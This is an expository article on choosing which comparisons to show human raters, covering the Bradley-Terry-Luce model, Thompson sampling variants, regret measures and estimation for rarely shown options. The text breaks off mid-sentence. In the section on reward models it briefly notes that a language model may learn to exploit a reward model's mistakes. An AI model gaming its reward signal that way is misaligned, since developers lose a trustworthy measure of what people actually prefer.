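# Choosing which comparisons to show a human rater: Thompson sampling, active selection and the accuracy of learned preferences

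## How preferences are learned from choices among a few options

Preference learning estimates what people favor from the choices they make. Researchers often ask people to compare things instead of grading them, because two people rarely mean the same thing by "seven out of ten," while most can say which of two things they like better. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a score for each thing. Developers of language models use the method to train chatbots, and websites use it to rank products, films and chatbots.

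Suppose a language model has written fifty answers to the same question, and a developer wants to know which ones people prefer. A rater sees two answers at a time and picks one. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. If the developer can pay for only 300 choices, they can show fewer than a quarter of those pairs and have to decide which.

Each of the fifty answers is an option. A presentation is the set of options that a rater sees together in one round, which here is a pair but could hold three or more. The rater may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a website or a survey respondent. A selection rule determines which presentation comes next, and selection is adaptive when the rule uses the rater's earlier choices.

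### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Getting from choices to scores takes a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater picks a given option from a given presentation. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives every option *k* a positive strength θ, and the probability that the rater picks *k* from a presentation *C* is that option's share of the total strength on show:

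$$p(k \mid C) = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j}$$

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first option beats the second two times in three, and wins four times in seven when all three appear together. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, trace the model for pairs to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, followed by Bradley and Terry's formulation in 1952. Luce and Plackett later extended the model to larger sets.

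For pairs, most people work with the logarithm of the strength, the score *u*. The formula then becomes a logistic curve in the gap between two scores:

$$p(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

When the gap is zero, each option has an even chance of winning. The stronger option wins about 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and about 95% when it is 3.

This formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to all fifty scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether the fifty answers are all excellent or all poor, and an analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Han and colleagues make the scores sum to zero. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a public ranking of language models, sets one model's score to zero. *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (Çapan,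 Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2019) makes the strengths sum to one, so that an option's strength is the probability that a person would pick it out of the full set. The choice of convention changes the options' numbers but not the predictions.

The model also relies on a strong assumption about human choice, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, the ratio between the probabilities of picking any two options does not depend on what else is in the presentation. If people pick the first answer twice as often as the second when only those two are shown, they must still do so when a third is added. An analyst can therefore use one set of strengths for every presentation and pool choices from different presentations into one estimate.

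Cases where the assumption is wrong are easy to find. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine guessing a stranger's favorite pet, with "dog," "cat" and "feline" as the possible guesses. If half of people prefer dogs, a model that gives "dog" and "cat" equal strengths correctly assigns each a probability of one half when they are the only options. Adding "feline" at the same strength makes all three probabilities one third, although a second word for cats should not change how many people prefer dogs. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild when all the data are pairs and serious when raters pick from longer lists.

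### Fitting the model to data

Given a record of choices, the likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to that whole record, which is one fraction of the kind above for every choice, all multiplied together. In the notation of Çapan and colleagues, if option *k* won *y* times and presentation *C* appeared μ(*C*) times, the product is:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\prod_k \theta_k^{\,y_k}}{\prod_C \left(\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j\right)^{\mu(C)}}$$

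The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of strengths that makes this number as large as possible.

Preferences between two options can be estimated by hand. Çapan and colleagues illustrate their model with a user who picks option A 10 times and option B 5 times. If *p* is the probability of picking A, the log-likelihood is 10 ln *p* + 5 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 2/3. The estimated strength of A is therefore twice that of B, and the gap between their scores is ln 2, or about 0.69.

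How far should anyone trust that gap? Each choice carries an amount of statistical information equal to *p*(1 − *p*), as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fifteen choices at *p* = 2/3 carry 15 × 2/9, or 3.33, and the standard error of the gap is one over the square root of that, about 0.55. The error is nearly as large as the gap itself. More choices in the same proportion shrink it slowly:

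| Choices of A and of B | Estimated score gap | Standard error | 95% range for the chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 41% to 85% |
| 100 and 50 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 59% to 74% |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 64% to 69% |

Halving the error takes four times as many choices. These figures are also based on the assumption that the number of choices was fixed before any results were seen, whereas an adaptive selection rule uses the results to set that number as it goes.

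A Bayesian analyst describes the same uncertainty with a posterior, the probability distribution over possible preferences given the choices so far. The analyst calculates it by multiplying the likelihood by a prior, the distribution that describes their beliefs before seeing any choices. If every value of *p* seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after 10 choices of A and 5 of B, the posterior probability that B is better is about one in ten.

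Pooling becomes useful with a third option. Suppose B also beats C by 10 choices to 5. The fitted strengths of A, B and C are then 4 to 2 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. The estimated gap between A and C is 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.77, which is larger than before because the variances of the A-B and B-C estimates add up. This kind of inference is why 300 choices can provide some information about all 1,225 pairs in the opening example.

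The method only works if comparisons link the options. If the fifty answers fell into two groups and no presentation ever mixed them, the data would not determine how the groups compare. The maximum likelihood estimate has a stricter requirement. Han and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a unique, finite estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. If an answer has won all its comparisons, no chain leads to it from the others. Raising its estimated strength then always fits the data slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit. With 300 choices spread over fifty answers, each appears about twelve times, and a very good answer could plausibly win all twelve. A suitable prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends partly on the prior.

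### Three goals that need different data

Which pairs the developer should show depends on what the data are for. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguishes between learning preferences accurately and making good decisions now. For language models, it helps to add a third purpose, producing training data for another model.

A developer who only wants to find the best option does not need to know whether the 37th answer is better than the 38th. The usual measure of failure is regret, the loss from showing or picking options worse than the best one. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives the common definition for a pair, which is the average probability that the best option would beat each of the two, minus one half. In the A, B, C example, A beats B with probability 0.67 and C with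 probability 0.80, so showing B against C gives a regret of (0.17 + 0.30) / 2, or about 0.23. "Weak" regret counts only the better of the two options and "strong" regret only the worse. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) instead measures regret in scores, as the best option's score minus the average score of the pair.

Under this definition, regret for a round is zero only when the best option is compared with itself or an equal, and the rater's choice then yields no information. Reducing regret can therefore mean collecting less useful data, and how much regret matters during testing depends on whether showing poor options does harm. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial with the testing of a skin cream. A bad treatment harms the patient in the trial, so the total regret over all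 rounds matters. The cream's maker cares only about the formula that finally goes on sale, so the relevant quantity is simple regret, the shortfall of the option recommended at the end.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the total regret a rule guarantees, the larger its simple regret may be. This is because keeping total regret low means trying inferior options a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas simple regret falls fastest when a rule tries every option in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem concerns options that return numerical rewards one at a time, not comparisons, and it matters mainly in long runs. Bubeck and colleagues also found that in small and moderate samples, rules built for low total regret can still give the better final recommendation. Three hundred choices among fifty answers is a small sample, so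 the theorem does not settle which kind of rule the developer should use.

**Estimating every option accurately.** A developer who wants to publish a ranking of all fifty answers needs accurate scores for all of them, including the 37th. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so Han and colleagues measure estimation error as the largest error in the score gap between any two options. This error depends heavily on coverage, which is how often and how evenly the options and pairs of interest appear in the collected comparisons.

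Han and colleagues quantify this dependence by treating the comparisons as an electrical network, in which each comparison is a wire joining two options. Two options with 10 direct comparisons and no other connection have a resistance of 1/10 between them. If they connect only through a third option, with 10 comparisons on each link, the resistance is 2/10, and extra routes lower it. The bound on the error in a gap grows with the square root of this resistance, plus a term for how well connected the whole network is. When each pair enters the data at random with its own probability, the guarantee for the worst gap depends on the smallest of those probabilities, so adding comparisons among a few favorites does not improve it.

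A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers to predict human choices. Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, which is to replace the final layer of a trained language model with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then maximizes the logistic likelihood above, with the network's outputs as the scores. Next, a developer trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

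For training a reward model, the exact order of the fifty answers hardly matters. The model has to generalize from them to answers that no rater has seen, so the comparisons should cover the kinds of questions and answers that it will meet later. Gaps in that coverage can be harmful because the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a danger that Liu and colleagues point out. A search for the best answer may produce poor comparisons for training, because it tends to end in close contests between similar answers, while the reward model learns most from pairs whose features differ clearly and whose outcome is still uncertain.

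### Where such data are used, and the uniform yardstick

Reward models are one of several uses for preferences learned from choices. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) lists surveys, expert reviews, search engines, recommender systems and the ranking of players in online games. Çapan and colleagues focus mainly on recommender systems, because users of these systems can choose only among the products, films or articles they are shown.

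Model leaderboards are perhaps the most visible case. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, an average of some 8,000 per model. That is far more data than the developer's 300 choices, but precision can still vary a lot between models. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124, plus or minus about 6 points, while an earlier preview of the same model is rated 1098, plus or minus about 16. The preview's margin would be roughly that much wider if it had a sixth as many votes.

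Uniform sampling, which shows every pair with equal probability, is the natural baseline for any selection rule. It needs no model of preferences and shows every option equally often on average. The textbook standard errors also remain valid, because the rater's earlier choices don't affect which pair is shown next. *Pure Exploration* calls uniform sampling "a good benchmark" when the number of rounds is large, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes evenly spread comparisons as a popular design.

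If raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly, the best-fitting scores also depend on the mix of pairs in the data, so an option's score is defined only for a specified mix. Chiang and colleagues use a uniform mix as the target. They deliberately collect more votes on some pairs than on others, then reweight the votes to match that target. In practice, the live site has stayed close to uniform sampling. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform," with extra sampling for new and leading models.

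If the developer with fifty answers samples pairs uniformly, only about 12 of the 300 choices will involve the best answer, because it appears in just 49 of the 1,225 pairs. The other 288 will compare the remaining answers with each other, and many of those comparisons will be between answers that nobody would ever use. Adaptive rules such as Thompson sampling shift those choices toward answers that could still be the best. Thompson sampling draws one set of preferences at random from the posterior and shows the options that are best under that draw.

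## How Thompson sampling picks the options to show

William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. Each treatment in a trial produces its own result, whereas a rater's choice only shows how an option fared against the others on display. Çapan and colleagues adapt the method to choices by combining it with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Their selection rule repeats four steps:

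1. Draw one complete set of strengths at random from the posterior.
2. Show the rater the *L* options with the highest strengths in that draw.
3. Record which option the rater picks.
4. Update the posterior and return to step 1.

The update needs only the win counts *y* and the presentation counts μ(*C*) from the likelihood. With strengths that sum to one, the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{choices}) \propto \frac{\prod_k \theta_k^{\,\alpha_k + y_k - 1}}{\prod_C \left(\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j\right)^{\mu(C)}}$$

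The numbers α describe the prior. When they all equal 1, every way of dividing the strength among the options is equally plausible beforehand, and the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. Çapan and colleagues call the model Dirichlet-Luce, after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for shares that sum to one.

The rule explores because it draws at random. In the earlier example, suppose a rater has picked A 10 times and B 5 times, and C has yet to appear. With a flat prior, A comes first in 57% of draws, C in 37% and B in 6%. A rule that shows two options would pair A with C in about 51% of rounds, A with B in 43% and B with C in 5%. C appears often because its strength is still as uncertain as it was at the start, so many draws place it high.

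The rule will then keep showing C if it wins, but if C loses most of its comparisons, its strength will be low in nearly every draw and the rule will seldom show it. A rule that always showed the options with the highest estimated strengths could instead drop a good option after a few unlucky losses and never collect the choices that would correct the mistake.

### Drawing from the posterior

The first step is hard because no standard routine draws from this posterior directly. Turning the formula into probabilities requires dividing by a constant, which the statistician Tom Leonard, writing about pairs in 1977, called a "very complicated function of factorials." Çapan and colleagues avoid calculating it by using a sequential Monte Carlo sampler, which approximates the posterior with a large collection of guesses called particles.

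Each particle is a full set of strengths for all the options. The sampler begins by drawing the particles from the prior and giving each a weight of 1. To make a Thompson draw, it picks one particle, with a probability proportional to its weight, and the rule shows that particle's top *L* options. Once the rater has chosen option *k* from presentation *C*, the sampler multiplies every particle's weight by the probability that the particle gave to that choice:

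$$w \leftarrow w \times \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j}$$

Suppose the rater sees A and B and picks B. A particle with strengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 gave B a probability of one third, so it loses two thirds of its weight. A particle with the ratio 2 to 4 to 1 loses only one third. The calculation is quick because it uses only the options shown.

After many rounds, a few particles hold most of the weight, and the collection no longer represents the posterior well. The sampler monitors this with the effective sample size:

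$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. (The formula printed by Çapan and colleagues omits the square in the denominator, which would reduce it to the total weight.) When the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, the sampler draws a new collection from the old one in proportion to the weights, so good particles appear several times and poor ones disappear.

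The sampler must then make the copies differ. For each of a particle's strengths in turn, it proposes a random new value from the range that the other strengths allow. It accepts the new value if the posterior density is higher. If the density is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. This step takes a lot of computation because it uses the full posterior formula, but the sampler runs it less often as the posterior narrows.

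The journal version of the work, *Dirichlet–Luce choice model for learning from interactions* (Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2022), compares the model with another Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which François Caron and Arnaud Doucet published in 2012. The two models reach similar estimates from the same batch of choices. The advantage of the Dirichlet-Luce model is that its posterior keeps the same form after every choice, which makes it easy to update between presentations.

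### Why a pair takes two draws

The simplest way to produce pairs is to set *L* to 2. The rule then shows the best and second-best options from a single draw, which is wasteful once the best option is clear. If A is the best option and beats B 67% of the time, the rule keeps showing A with B even when hardly any doubt remains about this. The average regret is 0.08 per round, or more than 800 over 10,000 rounds. Only showing A against itself would bring the regret to zero.

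If each draw's best option were paired with itself from the start, the posterior would never change. A good rule should compare different options while the best one is in doubt and stop once it is clear. A single draw gives no indication of whether the best option is still in doubt, but two independent draws do, because they usually agree on the best option when the posterior is narrow and often disagree when it is wide. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) bases its method on this.

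Double Thompson sampling, as they define it, keeps a separate posterior for each pair of options instead of using the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If option *i* has beaten option *j* *w* times and lost *l* times, the probability that *i* beats *j* has a Beta(*w* + 1, *l* + 1) distribution, the same flat-prior posterior as in the 10-to-5 example. Fifty answers need 1,225 of these distributions, and a rater's choice between A and B updates only one. The method therefore cannot use A's win over B and B's win over C to predict how A would do against C.

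In exchange, it can handle circular preferences. With these, there may be no option that beats all the others, so Wu and Liu look for the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others.

**Picking the first option.** For every pair, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the probability that *i* beats *j*. At round *t*, after *n* comparisons of the pair, the bound is the observed share of wins plus a margin:

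$$u_{ij} = \frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \ln t}{n}}$$

Wu and Liu use the value 0.51 in their experiments, and their proofs require a value above 0.5. The method counts how many opponents each option might still beat, meaning those for which the upper bound exceeds one half. It keeps only the options with the highest count. It then draws a probability for every pair from the Beta distributions and picks the remaining option that beats the most others in that draw.

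To pick an opponent for the first option, the method makes a fresh draw of each other option's probability of beating it. The method leaves out any option whose lower confidence bound, the share of wins minus the same margin, is above one half. Such an option almost certainly beats the first, so another comparison would add little. From the rest, the method picks the option with the highest draw. The first option also counts as a possible opponent, with its probability set to one half, so it faces itself if all the other remaining options have lower draws.

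Wu and Liu use an extreme case to show why the method needs confidence bounds. Option 1 beats every other option, but only 50.1% of the time. Option 2 always beats every option except option 1. In a typical draw, option 1 loses several of its near-even contests, so option 2 beats more opponents and the method keeps choosing it first. The method then often compares option 2 with option 1. After enough of these comparisons, option 2's upper bound against option 1 drops below one half, and the method removes option 2 from the candidates.

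With little data, though, the bounds rarely eliminate an option. At round 300, a record of 10 wins to 5 has a margin of 0.44 on either side of 0.67. An option's upper bound against an opponent can fall below one half only if the two have been compared at least 12 times, and with exactly 12 comparisons the option must have lost them all. A developer with 300 comparisons for fifty answers would rarely see that happen. Wu and Liu also report that such elimination seldom occurs in most practical settings, so the two draws mostly determine which options are shown.

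Wu and Liu prove that with *K* options and *T* rounds, the total expected regret grows no faster than *K*² log *T*, provided no two options are evenly matched. They measure regret by how many fewer opponents the displayed options beat than the Copeland winner does. If one option beats all the others and a further condition rules out certain ties, the bound improves to *K* log *T* + *K*² log log *T*. Earlier research had shown that growth with log *T* is unavoidable.

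They also ran simulations on five ranking functions for a search engine, using preference probabilities that other researchers had derived from Microsoft data. When one function beat all the others, double Thompson sampling had lower regret than the nine earlier algorithms they tried. In a second set, where three functions tied for the most wins, the basic version did worse than the strongest earlier algorithm because it kept switching between the winners. A refined version, which breaks ties by estimated regret, did better. Its regret also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 13% of the mean, compared with almost 200% for the strongest earlier algorithm.

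### Simulated tests of the Dirichlet-Luce rule

Çapan and colleagues tested their rule on simulated users whose true preference strengths they had set in advance. In the main experiment, the rule chose 5 of 50 options to show in each of 10,000 rounds, so it could try only a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.1 million possible sets. They compared it with TopRank, a 2018 algorithm that learns rankings from clicks.

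Regret is the total strength of the *N* best options minus the total strength of the *N* options that the rule put in the top *N* positions, summed over all rounds. The Dirichlet-Luce rule had lower regret than TopRank at every *N*, whether the strengths were sparse or dense.

This result is partly due to the design of the test. The simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly, as the Dirichlet-Luce rule assumes. TopRank works under a wider range of choice models, so it could not fully use that structure. The experiment therefore shows how much the assumption helps when it is true.

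The test against double Thompson sampling used pairs. With 50 options and users whose choices followed the model, the Dirichlet-Luce rule had substantially lower regret. Pooling, which double Thompson sampling lacks, probably explains much of the difference. The test measured weak regret, which suits a rule that always shows two different options, because the second option adds no regret when the best one is also shown.

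A harder test used four options. Option 1 beat each of the others 60% of the time, while the other three formed a circle in which each beat the next 90% of the time. No set of strengths can describe these preferences. The Dirichlet-Luce rule still had lower regret on average, but its regret varied widely from run to run. One likely reason is that, under this model, an option's apparent strength depends on which options it is compared with. A developer collects the data only once, so when regret varies this widely, a low average over many simulated runs gives limited assurance that regret will be low in that one run.

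In simulations with 100 options, showing more options at a time also helped the rule find the best two sooner. None of these experiments involved real raters. The journal version adds a test with music from Last.fm, but the researchers simulated those listeners too, using strengths estimated from listening data.

### How little attention weak options get

Low regret limits how often a rule can show a clearly inferior option. Each time the rule shows one, total regret rises by at least a fixed amount. If total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the number of times the rule shows that option can grow no faster than that.

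Wu and Liu give a formula for this. Suppose the best option is the first pick and a weaker option beats it with probability *p*. The expected number of comparisons between them is then at most about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D(p)}, \qquad D(p) = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)$$

plus terms that matter less in long runs. *D*(*p*) measures how easy it is to distinguish *p* from an even chance, so the rule spends the fewest comparisons on the options that are most obviously worse:

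| Chance that the best option wins | Comparisons in 10,000 rounds | Comparisons in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 163 | 244 |
| 80% | 48 | 72 |
| 95% | 19 | 28 |

Under Thompson sampling, increasing the number of rounds from 10,000 to a million yields only 50% more comparisons between a weaker option and the best one. If the weaker option loses 80% of the time, the standard error of the score gap, based on these comparisons alone, falls from 0.36 to 0.30. Under uniform sampling with fifty options, each option would appear about 400 times in 10,000 rounds and 40,000 times in a million, and its standard error would fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

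Thompson sampling compares two weak options even less often. For most such pairs, Wu and Liu prove a limit on the number of comparisons that grows with log log *T*, which rises only from 2.2 to 2.6 between 10,000 and a million rounds. The answers ranked 37th and 38th would hardly ever be compared, so a full ranking based on such data would have precise scores at the top and imprecise ones everywhere else.

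These limits matter little in the 300-choice example. At *T* = 300, the formula allows about 30 comparisons between the best answer and one that it beats 80% of the time. The developer has fifty answers, and comparing each one 30 times would take far more than 300 choices, so the choices run out long before the logarithm has any effect. The limits matter more for leaderboards and recommender systems, which collect thousands of choices.

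### Reserving a share for challengers

Neglecting the other options also makes it hard to confirm which option is best. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) points out that ordinary Thompson sampling picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. Once that probability reaches 95% for one option, the rule tests something else only about once in 20 rounds, so evidence that could raise the probability to 99% arrives very slowly.

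Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, first draws a leader in the usual way. It tests the leader with probability β, often one half. Otherwise, it keeps drawing from the posterior until a different option ranks first, and tests that option instead. In the 95% case, this raises the other options' share of the tests from 5% to about half.

The challengers split their half of the tests unevenly. An option that could still plausibly be the best wins more of the repeat draws, so it gets more tests. As evidence against it builds up, more of the tests go to other challengers. In the long run, the rule gathers about equally strong evidence against every option except the best.

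Russo proves that under this rule, the posterior probability that some other option is the best falls exponentially with the number of tests. With the ideal β, the rule achieves the fastest rate possible for any adaptive rule. The ideal β depends on the unknown qualities of the options, but setting β to one half always gives at least half that rate. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the probability falls only polynomially. The proofs assume that the possible qualities lie within a bounded range.

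Russo measured the size of the effect in a small simulation. It used five options with success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and recorded how many tests each rule needed to reach a given level of confidence about the best one. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed about as many tests as the top-two version at low confidence levels, but over 60% more to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. The top-two rules also needed fewer than half as many tests as uniform sampling.

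If the five options had the same averages but equal, normally distributed noise, Russo's formula with β at one half would give the best option 50% of the tests, the second about 40%, and the others about 6%, 3% and 1.4%. The weakest would receive around 140 tests out of 10,000, or 14,000 out of a million. Because its tests would grow in proportion to the total, its estimate would improve more slowly than under uniform sampling but much faster than if its tests grew only logarithmically.

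*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to a wider range of outcome distributions. It also proves that the guarantee still holds if the leader is the option with the best results so far, rather than one chosen by a random draw.

Both papers study options that return results one at a time. An obvious adaptation for comparisons is to show the leader and the challenger as a pair. Unlike double Thompson sampling, this rule would never pair an option with itself, so every choice would provide some information. It would also keep incurring average regret, which is acceptable when only the final decision matters.

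### Top-two sampling with preference data

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to preference data with a method called Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). The options are policies, which are rules for acting over a series of steps. The rater compares two trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the policies produce, rather than judging the policies directly. A trajectory could be a conversation of several turns or the steps by which a model generates an image.

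PSPL starts from an existing set of comparisons, which may come from an unreliable rater. One number measures how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they rate higher, and another measures how closely their ratings match the true rewards. PSPL uses the comparisons to form a posterior over the rewards and how actions lead from one state to the next.

In each round, PSPL draws two independent samples from this posterior, computes the best policy for each and runs both policies. The rater picks the better trajectory, and PSPL updates the posterior. At the end, it recommends the policy that is best under the most probable set of rewards and transitions.

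Agnihotri and colleagues describe PSPL as inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, but it has neither the β nor the repeated redrawing that sets Russo's rule apart, in which the second policy is redrawn until it differs from the first. As PSPL's posterior narrows, both draws increasingly produce the same policy, so challengers have no guaranteed share. In this respect PSPL is closer to double Thompson sampling. Its sampling step is much the same as the one in the earlier *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

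The guarantee also differs in that it bounds the simple regret of the policy PSPL finally recommends. In the simplest case, where each policy is a single choice among *A* options, the bound is roughly proportional to √(*A*/*N*), where *N* is the number of new rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The bound also falls exponentially as the initial dataset grows and the rater approaches an expert. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that PSPL keeps returning to every reachable combination of state and action, but they do not establish how often.

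Exact draws from the posterior are impractical here too, so the working version approximates each draw by refitting the model to altered data. For each draw, it keeps each new comparison with 75% probability and each old one with 60% probability, adds random noise to the prior, and finds the best fit. The two fits differ more when the data constrain the model less, so they can stand in for two posterior draws.

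Agnihotri and colleagues first tested PSPL on two small, common benchmark problems, swimming against a current and driving an underpowered car up a hill. PSPL had lower regret than both Dueling Posterior Sampling and a third method, LPbRL, even when it was given wrong values for the rater's reliability. LPbRL was at a disadvantage because it cannot use the initial dataset. Dueling Posterior Sampling did receive that data and, like PSPL, draws two policies per round. PSPL's advantage over it therefore probably comes from how PSPL models the rater and approximates the posterior, and is weak evidence about how to choose pairs.

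A larger test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of over 500,000 human preferences between generated images. PSPL started from 50,000 of these and then ran 100,000 new rounds for each group of similar prompts. Its final images scored higher than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling, though training took about 6% longer. People supplied only the initial preferences. In the new rounds, a simulated expert compared images using a weighted mix of two automatic quality scores, and Agnihotri and colleagues judged the final images by the same mix. The test therefore measures how well each method optimizes a known score, which is easier than learning what people like from their inconsistent choices.

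## What happens to the estimates of options that are rarely shown

Adaptive selection concentrates comparisons on the leading options, so many others get only one or two, or none. Their estimates then depend mostly on how the analyst's method treats missing data.

The methods can disagree widely. In the earlier example, a rater has picked A 10 times and B 5 times and has never seen C. The table gives each option's estimated share of the total strength under three methods, with a flat prior for the first two:

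| Method | A | B | C | 95% range for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.611 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.001 to 0.195 |
| Dirichlet-Luce | 0.431 | 0.235 | 0.333 | 0.013 to 0.842 |
| Maximum likelihood | twice B's | half of A's | undetermined | none |

### Ignoring what the rater saw

The Dirichlet-multinomial model is a standard way to estimate shares from counts. It treats every choice as a pick from the full set of options, even when the rater saw only some of them. With a flat prior, the estimate for each option is its number of wins plus one, divided by the total number of choices plus the number of options. The estimates here are 11/18 for A, 6/18 for B and 1/18 for C.

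The estimate of C's share started at one third and has dropped to 0.056, although the rater never had a chance to pick C. The model treats all 15 rounds as if the rater had seen C and chosen something else. It also gives a 97.5% probability that C's share is below 0.2, which is far too confident.

Çapan and colleagues describe the result as a self-reinforcing feedback loop. A low estimate keeps an option off the screen, and each round without it lowers the estimate further. Thompson sampling cannot be relied on to break the loop, because it samples from the same faulty posterior. If the rule shows the top two options from each draw, C appears in about 1.6% of rounds under this model, compared with more than half under the Dirichlet-Luce model. After 100 choices of A and 50 of B, C's chance of appearing in the next round would be less than one in a trillion.

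### Why the Dirichlet-Luce model leaves an unseen option alone

Under the Dirichlet-Luce model, a choice between A and B depends only on the ratio of their strengths, so C keeps its prior share of one third. A and B split the other two thirds 11 to 6.

Çapan and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of options and any sequence of choices, provided that the prior is a Dirichlet distribution. Let *x* be the share of an option that has never appeared. For every other option *j*, define its share of the remainder as

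$$u_j = \frac{\theta_j}{1-x}$$

These new shares sum to one. Now substitute θ = (1 − *x*)*u* into the probability of picking option *k* from a presentation *C*:

$$\frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j \in C}\theta_j} = \frac{(1-x)\,u_k}{\sum_{j \in C}(1-x)\,u_j} = \frac{u_k}{\sum_{j \in C}u_j}$$

The factor 1 − *x* cancels because the unseen option is never in *C*. No choice in the record therefore depends on *x*.

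The prior also splits into two parts. Let α₀ be the unseen option's prior parameter, *S* the sum of the other options' parameters and *K* the number of options. The Dirichlet density contributes the factor 1 − *x* to the power *S* − (*K* − 1), and the change of variables contributes it to the power *K* − 2. Altogether, the posterior is

$$p(x, u \mid \text{choices}) \propto x^{\alpha_0 - 1}(1-x)^{S-1} \times \prod_j u_j^{\alpha_j - 1} \prod_t \frac{u_{k_t}}{\sum_{j \in C_t} u_j}$$

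where *t* runs over the rounds. Everything before the multiplication sign involves only *x*, and everything after it involves only *u*. Integrating over *u* leaves a Beta(α₀, *S*) distribution for *x*, which is exactly its prior. In the example this is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third.

The same argument applies to a group of unseen options, and Çapan and colleagues point out that options added late, such as a newly released film on a streaming site, are protected in the same way.

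C's estimated share of the full set stays at 0.333, but the model's predictions about pairs can still change. Before any choices, C has an even chance of beating A or B. After the 15 choices, its predicted chance is about 41% against A and 53% against B, because A now looks stronger than average and B weaker. The 0.333 comes entirely from the prior, and with fifty answers and a flat prior it would be 0.02. The advantage of the Dirichlet-Luce model is that the range around the estimate stays wide, which a selection rule can use as a reason to try C.

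### When maximum likelihood has no finite answer

Maximum likelihood uses no prior. C's strength does not appear in the likelihood, so every value of it fits the 15 choices equally well.

Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite score to an option that has been compared only once, because that option has either won or lost all of its comparisons. If C meets A once and loses, the likelihood keeps rising as C's strength shrinks toward zero, so C's estimated score is minus infinity. If C wins, its estimated score is plus infinity.

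A finite estimate requires a chain of wins from every option to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check by eye. Whenever the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) lists the usual ways estimation fails: a competitor never loses or never wins, one group always beats another, or two groups never meet. He notes that these failures arise in online ranking systems, where new items enter continually.

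Connecting fifty answers takes at least 49 pairs, and a design that connects them with only 49 is called a spanning tree. If the rater judges each pair once, no chain of wins can lead back to the answer it started from, so no finite estimate of the scores exists. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses comparisons of this sort and therefore adds a penalty on large scores.

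Even 300 comparisons between random pairs may leave some of fifty answers without a win or without a loss. An answer with an 80% chance of losing each comparison has about a 9% chance of finishing without a win, and one with a 90% chance of losing has about a 30% chance. Even if all fifty were equally good, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one won or lost every time. An adaptive rule that drops weak answers after one or two losses makes such one-sided records far more common.

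### Keeping the estimates finite

Glickman describes two remedies that work by adding invented results to the data. The first gives each option a small number δ of wins and δ of losses against every other option. To choose δ, he suggests asking how likely a player should be to win again after winning the only game on record. If the answer is *q*, then

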